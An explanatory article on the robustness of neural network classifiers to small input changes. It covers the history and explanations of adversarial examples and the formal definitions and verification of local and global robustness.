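# Robustness of neural network classifiers to small input changes

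## How a small input change flips a classification

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a file, to one class from a fixed list. Even when a network classifies ordinary inputs very accurately, someone who can choose how to alter an input can usually switch its class with a change too small for a person to notice. A classifier is robust at an input if no sufficiently small change to that input switches the class. Most research on this weakness concerns images, where people can check by eye that the content has stayed the same.

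### From input to class

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture, three (red, green and blue) for a colour picture. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the answers on a large set of labelled examples mostly come out right. The last layer produces one number per class, the score (researchers also say "logit"). Scores can take any value, so a function named softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

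$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its confidence. If cat scores 2, dog 1 and truck 0, the confidences are 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier assigns the class with the highest score, here cat.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the same scheme in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and say only that one treats the outputs as probabilities. Their caution is justified, since softmax does not ensure that predictions made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, and it exaggerates them. With two classes, a gap of 5 already gives a confidence of 99.3%. A change to the input that shifts the gap by several points can therefore turn near-certainty in one class into near-certainty in another.

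The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie. The classifier's confidence changes gradually as an input approaches the boundary, but the predicted class changes abruptly when the input crosses it. With only two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign determines the class, and the boundary is where it equals zero. A classifier's robustness at an input is determined by how far that input is from the boundary, which requires a measure of distance.

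### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly use two distances to measure the size of an input change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Euclidean distance, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest change allowed under the chosen distance is called the radius, written ε.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 8/255 lets any number of these values each rise or fall by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range, so 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used this radius to train its network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial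 examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call it the most common choice for that collection.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) gives as 443/255. An L2 radius of 1.74 also allows a change to only three values, each switched from fully off to fully on. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure it uses, and Carlini and Wagner point out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

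Undefended networks fail at radii well below 8/255. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) ran several attacks (searches for a change that flips the class) against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Under the strongest attack, the network still classified about 56% of test images correctly at a radius of 1/255, 21% at 2/255 and 5% at 3/255. At 8/255, Salvatore and colleagues report 0% accuracy for a standard network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly.

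### How researchers found the effect

People were deliberately evading classifiers before deep learning. Spammers misspell suspicious words and add innocent ones, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the research field back to studies of spam filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented a general method that uses the gradient to change the input in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, until the input crosses the decision boundary. They first attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It soon labelled an altered 3 as a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled a 7.

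Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Against linear detectors, adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade detection. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because their score was almost flat over large regions and the attacker's search had no slope to follow. The search worked on neural networks too once it included a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless files.

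Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest L2 change that would make the network assign it. For every network and sample they studied, they found a hard-to-see change that caused a misclassification. They got AlexNet, a prominent classifier of the time, to label unrelated photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. The changes also caused errors in other networks. On handwritten digits, changes computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, which the search had not used.

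The best-known picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, then a leading network, classified a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. After the three added a faint pattern, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the pair. The L∞ radius was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own pixel scale, which corresponds to a single step of the 255. (The scales differ, so one cannot set 0.007 directly beside 8/255.)

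AlexNet and GoogLeNet are old models, but Salvatore and colleagues note the same vulnerability in CLIP, a later model that learned to match images with text from a massive dataset.

### Worst-case and random changes

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to flip its classification. For example, a two-class classifier might compute one linear score from 1,000 input numbers, using weights that are all either +0.1 or −0.1. An input with a score of +1 is assigned the positive class. Shifting every number by 0.02, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per number. Together, the 1,000 shifts lower the score by 2, from +1 to −1, and the class flips. Any shift over 0.01 per number would have been enough.

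If each number in the original input instead moves by 0.02 in a direction chosen by a coin toss, the individual shifts are as large as before but mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.002 × √1000, or about 0.063. A flip requires a drop of 1, which is almost 16 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random amounts, puts the chance below one in $10^{54}$.

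Both changes have the same size, 0.02 in L∞ and 0.63 in L2, and differ only in direction. With $n$ inputs and weights of size $m$, the worst change of size $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, while a random one typically shifts it by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 in the example and 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) cites proofs of the same square-root ratio, measured in L2, for linear classifiers and for more general ones.

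Experiments on real networks show that deliberately chosen distortions can cause far more errors than larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues could reduce one of their digit networks to 0% accuracy with an average distortion of 0.058. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors. In another demonstration, noise of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right.

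Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training with random noise makes a network more robust to adversarial examples. An ordinary digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random changes of the same size only lowered the error rate to 86.2%, while adversarial training, which uses the hardest changes one can find within the radius, lowered it to 17.9%. A classifier can therefore pass any number of random-noise tests even when the decision boundary is very close to the input, and a nearby adversarial example is no evidence that ordinary noise will ever produce it.

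### Why flips exist: near-linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. Early speculation had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity, and Szegedy and colleagues had pictured the examples as rare "pockets" in the input space. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Over a short distance, the score of a deep network should therefore behave much like the weighted sum in the example above, with thousands of tiny shifts adding up.

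If that is right, a very simple attack should succeed. The attack calculates once, for each pixel, which direction increases the error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this single step produced the 89.4% error rate mentioned above, and the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. The pixels in these images are nearly all ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The attack also raised the error rate of a purely linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. As the step grew, the scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong class persisted over a wide range, which suggests that the misclassified inputs are not confined to rare pockets.

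The linear account can also explain why changes that fool one network fool others. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. When a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) gave a related theoretical explanation, attributing the instability to classifiers too inflexible for the difficulty of the task.

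Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the linearity hypothesis appeared to be true. Salvatore and colleagues later objected that attacks which take many small steps, recomputing the direction each time, clearly outperform single-step attacks. Recomputing would gain nothing if the score were linear within the radius, so some curvature must matter. They also cited a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin, who argued that linearity is not a sufficient explanation and that the decision boundary tilts, passing close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

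Linearity also does not explain why training would put so much weight on patterns that people cannot see. The 1,000-input example assumes 1,000 weights of size 0.1, and linearity explains only what happens once a network has such weights.

### Why flips exist: predictive but fragile features

The answer of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is that those patterns work. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst allowed change δ:

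$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary inputs, but a well-chosen small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's pointed ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each training photograph. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with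 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

In a harsher version of the experiment, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. Every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". A network that had learned what people see would call the dogs in the test set cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the imperceptible changes, and what it learned must also hold for real photographs. I find this hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are pure noise.

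They also ran the converse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with considerable robustness, which suggests that the fragility comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features are the only cause. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit these features. The changes do not carry over to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Fragile features therefore explain only some flips. Philosophers have also asked whether these features are real regularities in the world or artifacts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses this question and describes an experiment in which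 people guessed the machine's label for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance. The patterns may be less alien to people than the features account implies.

### Newer accounts

More recent work links adversarial attacks to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links attacks to this interference. In this account, a small input change slightly alters many unrelated features, and because of the overlap, these effects add up in the feature that determines the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and vice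 versa, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

The two accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to represent and they overlap less.

Salvatore and colleagues think the explanation based on features is incomplete, because robust networks do more than ignore particular features. They measured the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class occupy roughly 20. A set that extends across nearly all dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change can flip the classification of any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have sets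 with fewer dimensions.

The correlation is clear, but the measured dimension may partly reflect the fragility it is supposed to explain. The sampling starts from random noise and stops once confidence passes the threshold. A fragile network needs only a tiny change to reach that threshold, so its samples remain close to the initial noise, which fills every dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues themselves say that the field has reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. For someone assessing a particular classifier, it matters more that none of these explanations gives the distance from a given input to the decision boundary. High accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal that distance either, as shown by the network that scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% on altered ones. Finding the distance requires a search or a proof, and both need an exact statement of which input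 changes the classifier must withstand.

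## Stating robustness as a property that can be checked

A property that a computer can check consists of a condition on the input, called the precondition, and a condition on the output, called the postcondition. Whenever the precondition holds, the postcondition must hold too. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) write robustness in this form in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, and the file format of VNN-COMP, an international competition for programs that verify neural networks, uses the same two parts.

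### Local robustness as a formula

Take one input $x$, such as a particular photograph, and a radius ε. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\forall x' : \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

The formula means that for every input $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most ε, the classifier assigns $x'$ the same class as $x$. The precondition is to the left of the arrow and the postcondition is to the right. The input $x$ stays fixed while $x'$ ranges over the whole perturbation set. The true class does not appear in the formula, so a classifier can be robust at an input that it misclassifies.

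For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels and an L∞ radius, the precondition sets a lower and an upper limit on each of the 784 pixel values, which gives 1,568 inequalities. If there are ten classes and the network classifies the image as a 7, the postcondition adds nine more, because the score for 7 must exceed each of the other nine scores. A verifier searches for an $x'$ that satisfies all the limits but violates at least one of the nine score inequalities. Any such $x'$ is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the property holds.

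The order of "there is" and "for every" matters in a definition of local robustness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) correctly explains in prose that there is one class that every input in the region receives. Its printed formula reverses the order, so that for every input there is some class with the highest score. Some class always has the highest score, so a verifier would prove the reversed version for any network. This is a good reason to read a specification aloud before trusting a proof of it.

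The same survey defines a targeted version, which rules out only one named class. The classifier could then label a slightly changed image of a stop sign "yield", for example, but never "speed limit 100". This version is easier to satisfy, and it may be enough where only one misclassification is dangerous.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In verification, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For local robustness, the bad event is an $x'$ in the perturbation set that the classifier assigns to a different class. One such input refutes the property, but testing can prove it only by covering the entire perturbation set, which is enormous even for tiny changes. If each of 784 pixels may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ images to test, or about $10^{374}$.

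Outside verification, engineers usually use "safety" to mean freedom from harm. A network can be robust without being safe in this sense, or the reverse. For example, a traffic-light classifier that labels every image "green" is robust at every input and every radius, but a car that relied on it would drive through red lights. Conversely, if a car brakes the same way for pedestrians and cyclists, a small input change that makes its classifier confuse the two violates robustness but causes no harm.

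*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines safety for a single decision, given an input, a region around it and a set of manipulations such as scratches or a changed camera angle. The decision is safe if no manipulation changes the class within the region. Accidents with self-driving cars motivate the work, but the definition does not include harm. It also does not include the likelihood of the input, and this distinguishes this kind of safety from the average error rate over many inputs.

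Huang and colleagues assume that people cannot tell the images in the region apart, so all of them have the same true class. If that holds, and the network classifies the original image correctly, any change of class within the region is an error. But the user supplies the region, and the verifier cannot test the assumption. If the region is large enough to include images of a different class, a proof of "safety" shows that the network misclassifies them.

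### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

A proof of local robustness covers the surroundings of one input. The obvious way to cover the whole classifier is to require local robustness at every possible input:

$$\forall x, x' : \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

This formula differs from the local one only in that $x$ also varies. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that no classifier with real-valued inputs satisfies this requirement at any radius unless it gives every input the same class.

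For example, a photograph of a cat can be turned into a photograph of a truck in 32 steps that each change no colour value by more than 8, because no value has to change by more than 255 in total. A classifier that met the global requirement at an L∞ radius of 8/255 would have to keep its answer at each step, and would therefore call the truck a cat. A classifier that labels both photographs correctly must violate the requirement in at least one of the 32 steps.

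A smaller radius only increases the number of steps. With real-valued inputs, the path also contains a point on the decision boundary where the classifier is not robust at any radius, because inputs of another class lie arbitrarily close to that point.

The argument requires a connected input space, meaning that one can move between any two inputs without a jump. Some data have gaps, such as a loan application that records whether the applicant owns a home, with no value between yes and no. If the radius is too small to cross such a gap, a classifier can assign homeowners to one class and everyone else to another without violating the requirement. Its output still cannot change along a continuous quantity such as income.

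### Does this make local proofs worthless?

Izza and Marques-Silva call work on local robustness misguided and certification of robustness futile. They argue that any VNN-COMP result declaring a network robust must be incorrect, because the competition checks only a random sample of inputs.

Their smallest example shows why this claim is too strong. They train a classifier on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The learned boundary lies at about 0.6946. The classifier is robust at the training input 0.7 for any radius below about 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it is not robust for any radius. A proof for 0.7 with radius 0.005 covers only the numbers from 0.695 to 0.705, so the failure at 0.6946 does not affect it.

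The theorem does show that we can't infer that a classifier is robust at every input from its robustness at the test inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva quote a published definition under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily guarantee a constant prediction "within some set around" it. They interpret the set as having the same fixed radius for all inputs, which rules out every useful classifier. If the set may shrink as inputs get closer to the boundary, only inputs exactly on the boundary have to fail, but the definition still can't hold for every input.

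They also tested the theorem on 13 binarised networks, a simplified type that suits logic solvers. The solver could choose both images of a pair freely, and for every network it found a pair that differed in one pixel and received different classes. Ten of these searches took under six seconds. The theorem already guarantees such a pair for any network that uses more than one class, so the new finding is the speed of the search. The images did not have to resemble digits or photographs, so the result provides little evidence about violations near real images.

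Izza and Marques-Silva argue against considering only realistic inputs, because nobody knows the true distribution of inputs, people estimate it from a negligible fraction of the input space, and an unlikely input is still possible. How much this argument matters depends on how freely someone can choose the starting input. Someone who can submit any image to an online service can start right next to the decision boundary, but someone who has to start from an ordinary photograph of a stop sign can't. In the stop sign case, robustness proofs at a representative sample of stop signs are relevant evidence. They support the claim that the classifier is robust on a stated share of a stated set of inputs, at a stated radius.

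### Global robustness with a confidence threshold

A global requirement can make sense if it permits flips where the classifier is unsure. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, add a confidence threshold κ:

$$\forall x, x' : \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

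Here $\mathrm{conf}(x)$ is the highest softmax value at $x$. Either input in a pair can be $x$, so the class may change between them only if the classifier's confidence is κ or lower at both. On the way from the cat to the truck, confidence must therefore drop to κ or lower before the class changes and stay there for at least a further distance of ε. Every decision boundary thus needs a buffer of low confidence. Athavale and colleagues also describe an earlier design with a similar effect, where the network returns an extra "don't know" class whenever the scores of the two leading classes are too close.

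Showing that a network violates a global requirement takes two runs, whereas a local requirement takes only one. In the local case, $x$ is fixed and its class is known in advance, so running the network on a bad $x'$ is enough to show a violation. In the global case, the network might classify one image as a cat and another as a truck. Neither result is a violation by itself, but together they violate the requirement if the images are close to each other. Computer scientists use the term two-safety property for a requirement that a pair of runs can refute.

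Ordinary verifiers handle one run at a time, so Athavale and colleagues feed $x$ to one copy of the network and $x'$ to another, and treat the pair as a single larger network. A run of this larger network contains both original runs, which turns the two-safety property into an ordinary safety property. This doubles the number of variables. The method also has to approximate softmax, because the underlying verifier cannot process exponentials.

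The experiments used small networks of up to 50 neurons. One network classified the 1,000 people in the German Credit dataset as good or bad credit risks with 71% accuracy. The verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. It proved global robustness above 0.75, even for the larger input distances tested. This guarantee extends to applicants outside the dataset, which no collection of local proofs can achieve. But it covers only applicants whom the network classifies with more than 75% confidence, and they could be many or few.

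A successful proof can be suspicious if the confidence threshold is low. With two classes, the winning class always has at least 50% confidence, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties, and the requirement is practically the same as the impossible one described earlier. Athavale and colleagues report proofs at confidence values above 0.5 for a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If this holds all the way down to 0.5, the network either never changes its prediction as a continuous input varies or stays close to 50% confidence around every change. Neither would be a sign of a good classifier. A constant classifier passes every robustness check, so a proof is informative only alongside evidence that the network classifies accurately.

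The same form can express the fairness requirement that two people who differ in a sensitive attribute, and hardly at all in anything else, should receive the same class. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, the verifier found pairs of people of different ethnicity who received different classes even at a confidence threshold of 0.99. It could rule out such pairs only at a threshold of 0.999, and that check took almost three hours.

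### Four definitions of an unchanged answer

So far the postcondition has been about the class. One can also require that the scores or confidences behind the class stay nearly the same. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions that different training methods imply, often without anyone stating them:

| Definition | What must hold for every $x'$ within ε of $x$ | Extra number to choose |
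|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class of $x$ has the highest score at $x'$ | None |
| Strong classification robustness | The output for the true class at $x'$ is at least η | η |
| Standard robustness | The outputs at $x'$ and $x$ differ by at most δ | δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The outputs at $x'$ and $x$ differ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x'$ and $x$ | $L$ |

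Classification robustness is close to the local formula above, but it refers to the true class, so it fails wherever the network misclassifies $x$ itself. The strong version is meant for training, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly, unlike the predicted class.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the outputs can change by at most $L$ times the input's distance from $x$, and that distance is at most ε, they can change by at most $L\epsilon$. With $L = 10$ and ε = 0.1, for example, the limit is δ = 1. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the outputs to change by the full δ at an input arbitrarily close to $x$, which Lipschitz robustness rules out.

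Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are softmax confidences and η is above 0.5, because no other class can score higher than one with more than half of the total. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, since the true class could have 42% and another class 45%. The converse also fails, because with ten classes the true class can have the highest confidence at 30%, far below η.

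In general, the two definitions about classes do not imply the two about the size of the change, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image raises the confidence to 91%, the class is still 7, so classification robustness holds, but standard robustness fails for any reasonably small δ. If the confidence instead drops to 49% and the class becomes 9, the output has barely changed, so standard robustness holds, but classification robustness fails.

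The conflict disappears when the leading class is far enough ahead. If no class's confidence can change by more than δ, the predicted class cannot change as long as it leads every other class by more than 2δ. If the network assigns 85% confidence to a 7, that class leads by at least 70 percentage points, so any δ below 35 points rules out a change. If it assigns 51% to a 7 and 49% to a 9, δ would have to be below 1 point.

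Casadio and colleagues consider standard robustness right in both 51% cases and advise avoiding class-based definitions where possible. This is good advice for training, because if a 7 and a 9 in the training data are so alike that their perturbation sets overlap, classification robustness requires two different answers for each image in the overlap, which no classifier can give. I think the advice is less convincing for assessing a finished system, because many systems act on the class alone. If a 7 and a 9 lead to different actions, the system's action changes with the slip from 51% to 49% but not with the rise to 91%.

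Classification robustness is also the easiest definition to interpret, as Casadio and colleagues acknowledge. They rate Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable but the hardest to interpret. Choosing $L$ means deciding how much confidence may change per unit of pixel distance, and there is seldom a principled way to relate the two.

### What a verifier found and what random sampling missed

Casadio and colleagues then measured how often networks satisfy these definitions. They used two sets of small greyscale images, one of clothing and one of German traffic signs, each with ten classes. The networks they checked with Marabou, a widely used verifier, had a single hidden layer of only 30 neurons, which comes to about 24,000 parameters for the clothing images. The L∞ radius was 0.1, about three times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do.

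For networks trained in the ordinary way, the verifier could establish classification robustness for 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs, or about three images and one image out of 200. Larger versions of the same networks correctly classified 88.2% of clothing images and 92.4% of traffic signs when the test images were unaltered.

When Casadio and colleagues instead drew random inputs from the perturbation sets, 100% satisfied standard robustness and more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.5% and 0.5%, which concern a different definition, and Casadio and colleagues do not state which networks produced the sampling figures. Sampling also measures the share of random points that pass, whereas the verifier counts the images with no failing point anywhere in their perturbation sets. Casadio and colleagues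 call the sampling scores deceptive and leave them out of their detailed comparison.

Training for Lipschitz robustness helped the networks satisfy standard robustness, a weaker definition. After this training, the verifier could guarantee that the outputs would stay within the limit for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, up from 0.5% and 0%. It could guarantee that the class would stay the same (classification robustness) for only 34% and 4.5%.

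The choice of δ helps explain this gap. The verifier worked with raw scores because it could not handle softmax, and the limit was δ = 10. A shift of 10 in a single score is enough to reverse a near-certain answer, and a network whose scores never differ by more than 10 would pass automatically. A standard robustness figure of 97% therefore means very little without δ and the scale of the outputs.

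No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. Casadio and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the tools, since verifiers such as Marabou could not yet handle the property. All these numbers are now dated, but the logical differences between the definitions still hold. By November 2025, Afzal and colleagues were running experiments on 8,870 benchmark problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters.

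### Letting confidence decide what counts

Afzal and colleagues focus on the predicted class again and add confidence to the local formula. Their relaxed robustness allows the class to change only where the network has low confidence: for every $x'$ within ε of $x$, either the class stays the same or the confidence at $x'$ is below a threshold τ.

In one of their examples, a network correctly classifies a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse with 85.64% confidence. The network calls another version of the photograph, within an L∞ radius of 16/255, a deer, but with only 24.13% confidence, just ahead of horse at 20.42%. Similarly, its label for a photograph of an aeroplane changes from aeroplane with 88.87% confidence to automobile with 22.13%. The standard definition counts both changes as violations of robustness. With the confidence threshold τ set to 80%, the verifier proved relaxed robustness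 for these photographs, which means that no allowed change produces a wrong class with 80% confidence or more.

Strong robustness as Afzal and colleagues define it, which is different from strong classification robustness, also rules out large losses of confidence. If the network's confidence at $x$ is at least $\tau_1$, then every $x'$ must keep the class with confidence above $\tau_2$. In one example, a small change to a photograph of a ship lowers the network's confidence from 96.17% to 22.21%. The network still classifies it as a ship because the other nine classes share the remaining 78% and none gets more than 22%. This change does not violate the standard definition, but it violates strong robustness with $\tau_2$ at 30%. Afzal and colleagues show similar drops for a horse, from 97.72% to 27.85%, and a deer, from 93.87% to 27.46%.

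When the starting confidence is at least $\tau_1$, strong robustness implies ordinary local robustness, which implies relaxed robustness. An image with starting confidence below $\tau_1$ satisfies strong robustness automatically. A third variant, smoothness, limits how far confidence can rise or fall. One photograph of a truck violates it because the network's confidence starts at 51.04% and can rise to 96.57% or fall to 3.7%.

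Relaxed robustness resembles the global requirement of Athavale and colleagues but is more lenient in one respect. Suppose a classifier labels an image a horse with 99% confidence and, after a small change, a deer with 79% confidence. If both thresholds are 80%, this violates the global requirement, because the confidence for one of the two images is above the threshold. Relaxed robustness allows the change in label because it depends only on the confidence for the changed image, which is below the threshold.

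To avoid the exponentials in softmax, Afzal and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with a minimum lead over the second-highest score:

$$\delta = -\ln\left(\frac{100}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For τ = 80 this gives about 1.39. If the top score leads by less than that, confidence is certainly below 80%. A lead of 1.39 does not guarantee 80% confidence, however, because several rivals can share the rest. With ten classes, it guarantees only about 31%. A successful proof therefore shows that no flip reaches 80%, but a reported counterexample might have any confidence from 31% upwards, so one should compute its actual confidence before calling it a violation.

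Whether relaxed robustness is good enough depends on how the system handles uncertain answers. If it passes every answer below 80% confidence to a person, a flip to "deer" at 24% only takes some of that person's time. If it always acts on the top class, that flip has the same effect as one at 99%, yet the relaxed definition permits it. The relaxed definition may also permit few flips in an undefended network, where flips can have very high confidence, as when a panda was classified as a gibbon.

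## Telling a robustness violation from a wrong prediction

A network that switches its answer after a small change to the input violates local robustness, but the new answer is not necessarily wrong. The original answer may have been wrong, or the change may have moved the input into another class. A network can also give the same wrong answer for every input in a perturbation set without violating local robustness. To interpret a robustness figure, one needs to know what the new answer was supposed to match.

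### Three tests for a changed input

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts several incompatible definitions from the literature by that comparison. Below, $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed one, class is the network's answer and true is the correct answer.

| Test | $x'$ counts as a failure if | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $\mathrm{class}(x') \neq \mathrm{class}(x)$ | None |
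| Corrupted instance | $\mathrm{class}(x') \neq \mathrm{true}(x)$ | The true class of the original |
| Error region | $\mathrm{class}(x') \neq \mathrm{true}(x')$ | The true class of every changed input |

The prediction change test is the same as the local robustness formula. The corrupted instance test treats $x'$ as a damaged copy of $x$, which the network should still assign to the true class of $x$. The error region is the set of all inputs that the network misclassifies, and the network fails the error region test when a change moves the input into this set.

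The tests are interchangeable when two conditions hold, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness (the network classifies $x$ correctly) and truth proximity (the change preserves the true class). Class($x$), true($x$) and true($x'$) are then the same class, so comparing any of them with class($x'$) gives the same result. If only initial correctness holds, the prediction change and corrupted instance tests still agree, and if only truth proximity holds, the corrupted instance and error region tests still agree.

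With two classes, the three tests agree on a changed input only if both conditions hold. If either fails, the three reference answers include both classes, so the network's new answer matches at least one and differs from at least one. With more classes, the tests can also agree when a condition fails, if the new answer happens to differ from all three references.

### A diagnosis from one number

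Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a single blood value is 10.0 or higher, but a model has learned to label patients ill only at 10.4 or higher. The robustness radius is 0.3.

A patient at 10.05 is ill, but the model labels the patient healthy. The perturbation set runs from 9.75 to 10.35, entirely below the 10.4 threshold, so the label stays "healthy" throughout. The prediction is therefore robust but wrong, and a proof of local robustness would show only that no change within this set corrects it.

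The model is right at 10.6, but the perturbation set extends down to 10.3. A change to 10.35 flips the label to "healthy", and the ill patient may go untreated.

Changing the input from 10.2 to 10.45 flips the model's label from wrong to correct. This flip also violates local robustness, even though it improves the answer.

A perfect model would have its threshold at 10.0, so it would label a patient at 9.9 healthy and a patient at 10.1 ill. Both labels are right, even though its prediction changes within the radius, as any correct model's must.

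| Change | Answers | True classes | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.05 → 10.2 | healthy, healthy | ill, ill | pass | fail | fail |
| 10.6 → 10.35 | ill, healthy | ill, ill | fail | fail | fail |
| 10.2 → 10.45 | healthy, ill | ill, ill | fail | pass | pass |
| 9.9 → 10.1 | healthy, healthy | healthy, ill | pass | pass | fail |
| 9.9 → 10.1, perfect model | healthy, ill | healthy, ill | fail | fail | pass |

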